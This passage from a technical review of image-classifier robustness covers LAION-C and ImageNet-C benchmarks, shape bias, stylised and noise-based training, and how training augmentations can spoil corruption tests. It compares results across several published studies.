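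Comparing the best model with the best person somewhat favours the models. Each person worked with only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the highest of 18 model scores will tend to be further above average than the highest of six human scores. But the models' lead on geometric shapes and the checkerboard is far too large to be explained by this difference in numbers. The 4-point human lead on mosaics is within the sampling error, since one person's score for a distortion comes from 300 pictures.

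A high score on LAION-C does not show that a model recognises objects by global shape. Models and people tended to make mistakes on different pictures, with an error consistency of at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues suggest that some models recognised heavily covered objects from the bits of background still visible between the stickers. The models did no better than the best people on mosaics, which preserve mainly the coarse arrangement of the picture.

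ResNet-50's score on glitched pictures also shows why the glitch distortion can't replace a region swap. Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet-50 kept 94% of its accuracy after a 3×3 shuffle, while the ResNet-50 in LAION-C classified only 20.8% of glitched pictures correctly. The tests used different copies of the model and different pictures, but the large gap suggests that the lines and colour shifts caused many of the errors.

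The two vision-language models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, close to the scores of the best human participants. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Is LAION-C solvable?

If a distortion removed all information about the object, we could learn nothing about a classifier from its low score. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training pictures and tested it again. If the network could learn to recognise the objects, the distortions must have left some useful information in the pictures.

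| Distortion | Before, all strengths | After, all strengths | After, strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |

The check succeeds for most of the benchmark but largely fails for the strongest stickers, where accuracy is 14.3%, not far above chance, even after training on this exact distortion. This is unsurprising, since 1,200 randomly placed stickers would cover more than 99% of a 224-pixel picture. A tester should leave this level out of comparisons or report it separately.

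Two rows of the table also don't match the paper's more detailed results. The table gives scores before training of 64.4% for geometric shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but averaging the detailed scores across the five strengths gives 12.3% and 45.4%. The gain on geometric shapes could therefore be about 25 points or about 78. The scores after training are more consistent, though the sticker average is 61.0% in the detailed results. The argument depends on what the network could do after training, so the errors don't overturn it, but the sizes of the gains for these two distortions are too unreliable to quote.

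The check shows that the pictures contain information about the category, though not necessarily about shape. Li and colleagues say the trained network probably relies on features that people don't use. A patch of blue between stickers may be enough to separate boats from chairs.

### Choosing a benchmark

The right benchmark depends on what the classifier trained on and what the tester wants to claim.

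| Claim | Classifier | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| It copes with unfamiliar noise | trained on clean ImageNet pictures | the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, at each severity |
| A training method helps beyond the damage it resembles | trained on altered pictures | ImageNet-C-bar alongside ImageNet-C |
| It copes with unfamiliar damage | trained on web pictures | LAION-C, with a separate score for each distortion |
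| It will work with a real camera | any | 3D corruptions, plus photographs from that camera |
| It relies on global shape | any | a region swap with controls |

ImageNet-C is still useful for measuring how often a web-trained model misclassifies noisy pictures. A hospital or a car maker cares about that error rate whether or not the model was trained on noisy pictures. But showing that the model generalises to new types of corruption requires testing it on types that were not in its training data.

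Li and colleagues also compared how LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank their 40 models. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks rank about 17% of model pairs in opposite orders. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which of two similar models looks more robust.

If the training data is public, the tester can search it for pictures like the test pictures. If it is secret, as with most commercial models, the tester can't fully rule out overlap with a published benchmark. LAION-C has been on the web since 2025, and although Li and colleagues ask people not to train on it, a later web crawl could collect its pictures or imitations of them. A tester can reduce this risk by inventing a new distortion and keeping it private until after the test.

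## Whether training for shape or on noise makes a classifier robust

Noise hides the fine texture of an animal's coat before it hides the outline, so training a classifier to rely on shape should make it more robust to noise. Researchers often draw this conclusion from shuffled, noisy and cue-conflict pictures. Testing this causal claim requires changing how much a classifier uses shape without changing anything else that could affect its robustness.

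### Training on stylised pictures

Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Training a ResNet-50 on these pictures greatly raised its shape bias. It also helped the network classify images with most of the distortions they tried, including noise and low contrast, although it had trained on none of them. They attributed this to the shape bias, because shape stays fairly stable when noise distorts texture.

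Their ImageNet-C results are less clear. The last column below converts the corruption error for Gaussian noise into accuracy, using AlexNet's error of 88.6%.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7% | 29% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3% | 37% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3% | 41% |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8% | 33% |

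The network trained only on stylised pictures had a slightly worse mean corruption error than the ordinary one, partly because it was much less accurate on clean photographs. Under Gaussian noise, however, it kept 61% of its clean accuracy, compared with 38% for the ordinary network. Training on both kinds of picture gave the best overall result, but further training on ordinary photographs then undid about 60% of the improvement in mean corruption error.

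The stylised network did worse than the ordinary network on defocus blur, with a corruption error of 88.8% compared with 74.7%. This is a problem for the shape explanation, because blur leaves the outline of a large animal visible and a network that relies on global shape should handle it well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

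Stylising the training pictures makes texture useless as a clue to the class, and it also makes the pictures far more varied. Either change could have produced the robustness.

### Separating shape from variety

To remove texture without also varying style, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours. They also made stylised edge maps and blended some of these half and half with the original photographs.

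The networks were all ResNet-18s trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Each one except the ordinary network trained for 75 epochs on its special pictures, then for another 75 with ordinary photographs included. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The shape and texture answers below are for 100 cue-conflict pictures, and corruption accuracy is the average over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

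| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

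The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on corrupted pictures. The network trained on blended pictures was the most accurate on corrupted pictures but gave only 22 shape answers.

Mummadi and colleagues compared networks by their number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. Ranking them by shape bias reverses the order, because the edge-map network also gave more texture answers. The researchers' conclusion holds with either measure. The rank correlation with corruption accuracy is −0.14 for shape answers and 0.26 for shape bias, and with six networks neither is distinguishable from zero.

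The best evidence that style matters comes from repeating the experiment with another architecture, DenseNet-121. Training on photographs blended with plain edge maps gave 65.0% accuracy on corrupted images, while using stylised edge maps gave 79.0%. Both sets of blends contained the same photographs and contours, so the 14-point difference must come from the styles. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings.

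Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising images is strong data augmentation, provided they stay fairly close to natural photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. A larger test with 200 classes also fits this conclusion. Adding edge maps to stylised training raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

This is good evidence that giving more shape answers on cue-conflict pictures doesn't in itself make a network robust. It is weaker evidence about global shape, because an edge map consists of thin lines, and a network can learn to recognise an ear or a hoof from a few of them. Noise and blur both damage thin lines, so a network that relied on them could be fragile even if the coarse arrangement of parts would have been a reliable cue.

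### How ordinary augmentation changes shape bias

Simpler changes to the training pictures than stylising them can also raise shape bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, applying each change to half of the training pictures.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Clean accuracy |
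|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| All three | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| All three, with larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, applied more often and for longer | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

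Gaussian noise had the largest effect of any single change. Rotating the pictures and blanking out squares (Cutout) had little effect. Shape answers more than tripled between the first and last rows, so the rise in shape bias didn't come only from fewer texture answers.

Cropping matters because standard training cuts a random piece from each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a zebra may show only its flank, which leaves the stripes as a reliable clue but not the outline. Hermann and colleagues' larger crops covered at least 64% of the photograph. Replacing random crops with centre crops, with no other change, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

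These results make it harder to conclude that shape bias causes robustness, because noise in training also raises shape bias. If a noise-trained network is both more robust and more shape-biased, the noise may have caused the two changes separately. Higher shape bias also did not always come with higher accuracy. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% with standard training to 30.9% with all three changes and larger crops. The training in the last row raised shape bias by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches was 30.5%.

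### Training on noise

The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on noise in 2018 failed on a different kind of noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results from milder noise. They took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the pictures in each batch. They also tuned σ and found that it had a crucial effect on robustness.

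They then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a second network, the generator, learns to make as harmful as possible. Training solves

min over θ, max over φ: average of L(f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ = ε

Here f_θ is the classifier, L is its loss on picture x with label y, and δ is noise from the generator, whose weights are φ. The noise has a fixed length ε, so the generator can't raise the loss simply by making the noise stronger. It also treats every pixel separately, so it can't produce a pattern across the picture. It can still change how the noise values are distributed, for instance by making a few very large and the rest small.

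The procedure alternates between the two networks:

1. Update the generator so that its noise causes the classifier a larger loss.
2. Update the classifier on a batch with 50% clean pictures, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from earlier versions of the generator.
3. At regular intervals, replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

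The earlier versions keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. The fresh start stops the generator from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

Training on plain Gaussian noise beat almost all earlier methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, and training on learned noise did better still. Rusak and colleagues took their candidate values of σ from the noise levels in ImageNet-C, so the benchmark's noise scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions. But the improvement extended to the other corruptions, which is more convincing. Letting the noise generator correlate neighbouring pixels within 3×3 areas also helped with snow, which looks similar to that noise. Adding stylised images to the training batches helped further.

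Training on noise can make a network more robust to other damage, but not necessarily because the network relies more on shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training, which also raises shape bias, makes a network's filters smoother, and that smooth filters block noise in individual pixels. A filter that averages a 3×3 area cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, whether the area contains a stripe or part of an outline. Such a filter also blurs fine texture, so it could raise shape bias as a side effect.

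### Noise errors and adversarial examples

In 2019, Ford and colleagues argued that errors on noisy pictures and adversarial examples are closely related, so that reducing one should reduce the other. Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest mistake is then

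distance = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.233. Noise of that strength typically moves a 224-pixel picture by about 39, so a mistake lies roughly 167 times closer than the typical noisy copy. An attack that can search for the worst direction will find it.

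A similar result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if fewer than half of the noisy copies are mistakes, at least half of all the copies lie within that same distance of a mistake. A small error rate under noise therefore guarantees that many noisy pictures have adversarial examples nearby.

The same formula shows why training on noise is a weak defence against attacks. Reducing errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 increases the distance only from 0.233 to 0.372. This fits the results of Rusak and colleagues, whose noise-trained networks resisted attacks only slightly better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

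Adversarial training was even less reliable as a defence against corruptions. Rusak and colleagues report that Ford and colleagues had mixed results on small images, with large drops in accuracy on some corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on full ImageNet and found that its accuracy fell slightly on elastic distortion and JPEG compression and severely on several other corruptions. There is little reason to expect the geometric argument to apply to fog, because fog changes the contrast of the whole image, whereas Gaussian noise and small adversarial attacks change individual pixels.

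### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Comparing many networks can show whether shape bias and robustness tend to occur together, but only if the networks are otherwise similar. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, which used no pictures from outside ImageNet. The paper's robustness score averages accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a set of naturally difficult photographs.

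Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with this score, but it correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and repainted pictures. This makes sense because those pictures lack natural texture. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Across all 48 networks, those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

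Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how much accuracy each network kept when only the lowest spatial frequencies remained. Among networks without adversarial training, the accuracy kept correlated moderately with robustness, which gives some support to the idea that using coarse content makes a network more robust. But a network with a high shape bias didn't necessarily keep more accuracy. The one trained on stylised pictures kept 56%, less than the 63% kept by the standard ResNet-50, which had a shape bias of only 21%. Stylised training had evidently increased the use of contours without increasing the use of coarse content.

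A modern training recipe appears to make a ResNet-50 more robust without raising its shape bias. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 17%, slightly below the standard network's 21%. Yang and colleagues report a mean corruption error of 66.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, 10 points lower than the standard network's. The two studies may have used different copies of the modern network.

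The anagram test is a better measure of global shape, and its scores correlated strongly with robustness to noise. However, the models that Doshi and colleagues compared differed in architecture as well as training. When Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture fixed, many correlations from earlier studies disappeared.

The missing experiment is to train two networks with the same architecture on equally varied pictures, changing only whether the task requires using the arrangement of parts. If the network with the higher anagram score were also more robust to noise, that would be good evidence that global shape helps. Stylised and adversarial training can't replace this experiment because they hardly change the anagram score.

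### Different damage favours different cues

An average over 15 corruptions can hide cases where shape helps. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained one ResNet-50 with half of its images replaced by versions that emphasise contours, and another with half replaced by shuffled patches. They then trained models with two versions of AugMix, one mixing only colour changes and the other only spatial changes, such as shifts and rotations. They expected colour changes to encourage reliance on shape and spatial changes to encourage reliance on texture.

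| Corruption | Contours | Shuffled patches | AugMix, colour | AugMix, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% | 52.7% | 43.0% |
| Motion blur | 45.1% | 46.1% | 50.9% | 66.9% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 64.9% |
| Contrast | 41.7% | 39.2% | 68.9% | 45.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% | 58.1% | 55.4% |

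The networks meant to use shape did better with noise, while those meant to use texture did better with blur and elastic distortion, which Qiu and colleagues suggest change shape more than texture. The comparison didn't include an ordinary ResNet-50, so the 9-point gap under noise could mean either that contours helped the shape networks or that shuffled patches hurt the texture networks.

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the training changes resemble the corruptions. A picture blended with shifted copies of itself looks like motion blur, as Mintun and colleagues had noted, and two of the colour changes directly alter contrast. The two AugMix versions differ most on motion blur and contrast. Qiu and colleagues also mention such similarity as a possible explanation for the shuffled-patch network's results.

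Which cue is more reliable also depends on the type of object. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on pictures that contained only contours or only shuffled patches, then tested them on corrupted pictures of the same kind. For manufactured objects, accuracy was 34% with contours and 19% with patches. For animals, it was 25% with contours and 28% with patches. Training for shape may therefore suit a classifier of manufactured objects better than a classifier of animals.

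### Robust training without shape, and agreement with people

Recent methods can improve robustness without targeting shape. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method works on the filters in a network's first stage. Early in training, it compares each filter's responses to clean and corrupted copies of the same pictures and keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least. It replaces the rest with altered copies of the filters it kept, such as flipped versions, and normal training continues.

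For a standard ResNet-50, the method reduced mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. On ImageNet-C-bar, error fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%. The method selects filters for stability, and a stable filter could respond to an outline, a broad stripe or a patch of colour.

Robustness doesn't make a network classify as people do, either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently labeled differently. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

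Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The average over the four had to be 50%, because every human answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers being compared. But a classifier that drew the line between categories where people do would have agreed with them far more often than the others did, and none of the four stood out in this way.

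Another 17 robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, gave results that are easier to interpret. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks on these pictures, so adversarial training may still have increased the classifiers' agreement with people somewhat.

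### Choosing an augmentation

It makes more sense to choose training changes based on the damage expected in a classifier's input images than on how the changes affect shape bias. The table gives starting points based on the experiments above and lists the tests that each change makes less informative.

| Failure | Training change to try | Tests that are no longer unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | mild Gaussian noise on half of each batch | Gaussian noise and, to some extent, other pixel noise |
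| Motion blur, zoom blur or elastic distortion | AugMix with spatial changes | motion and zoom blur |
| Low contrast | AugMix with colour changes | contrast and brightness |
| Paintings | stylised pictures mixed with ordinary ones | repainted and cue-conflict pictures |
| Sketches | colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops | colour, blur and noise tests |

The tester should check clean accuracy and all the other corruptions after each change to the training. Training on stylised pictures alone made the classifier worse on blurred images, and Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased network lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy. If the images will be corrupted in several ways, a mixture of augmentations is usually safer. The full version of AugMix, which uses both colour and spatial changes, averaged 61.5% in Qiu and colleagues' tests, better than with either kind of change alone.

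### Why training can spoil a test

Changing very few of a network's weights can make it much more accurate on a corruption. Mummadi and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and offset values in its normalisation layers, which make up about 0.1% of its weights. Retraining on blurred pictures raised its accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on stylised pictures instead raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters stayed the same, so the network must already have had useful features that it made little use of.

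A high score on a familiar corruption may therefore reflect a small adjustment to that corruption. The same problem affects tests of shape. Mummadi and colleagues' ordinary network recognised 18.5% of edge maps, while the one trained on edge maps recognised 77.9%. The trained network's score shows that networks can learn to read edge maps, but not how well a network copes with an unfamiliar kind of picture that has only contours.

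Some ordinary training methods also resemble region swaps and patch shuffles, though less obviously. CutMix pastes in rectangles that create straight seams and can hide part of an object. Random erasing fills a rectangle with blank or random pixels, so the network has to recognise the object from what remains. Neither method rearranges an object's parts, but both teach the network to classify fragments, and a shuffled picture consists of fragments and seams. After such training, a network could lose less accuracy under a patch shuffle even if its use of global shape had not changed.

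CutMix may partly explain why the modern ResNet-50 did much better than the standard one on Burgert and colleagues' 6×6 shuffle. Training the same architecture with and without CutMix, while keeping the rest of the recipe the same, would show how much CutMix contributed.

The controlled swap described earlier is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares ordered and exchanged quadrants with the same grey bands in both versions. Familiarity with fragments and artificial edges should help with both, so the difference in accuracy still mainly reflects the arrangement. Training on shuffled patches, however, teaches the network to give the same label whatever the arrangement. A small loss of accuracy after a swap would still correctly show that this network relies little on arrangement, but it wouldn't show what a network learns from ordinary photographs.

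Before running a test, the tester should list every augmentation used at each stage of training, including any pretraining, and check whether any match or resemble the test. One family of image damage should stay out of both training and tuning. For example, a tester who trains on Gaussian noise and uses speckle noise to choose σ can't then treat impulse noise as entirely unfamiliar, but could still use a mosaic or a region swap.
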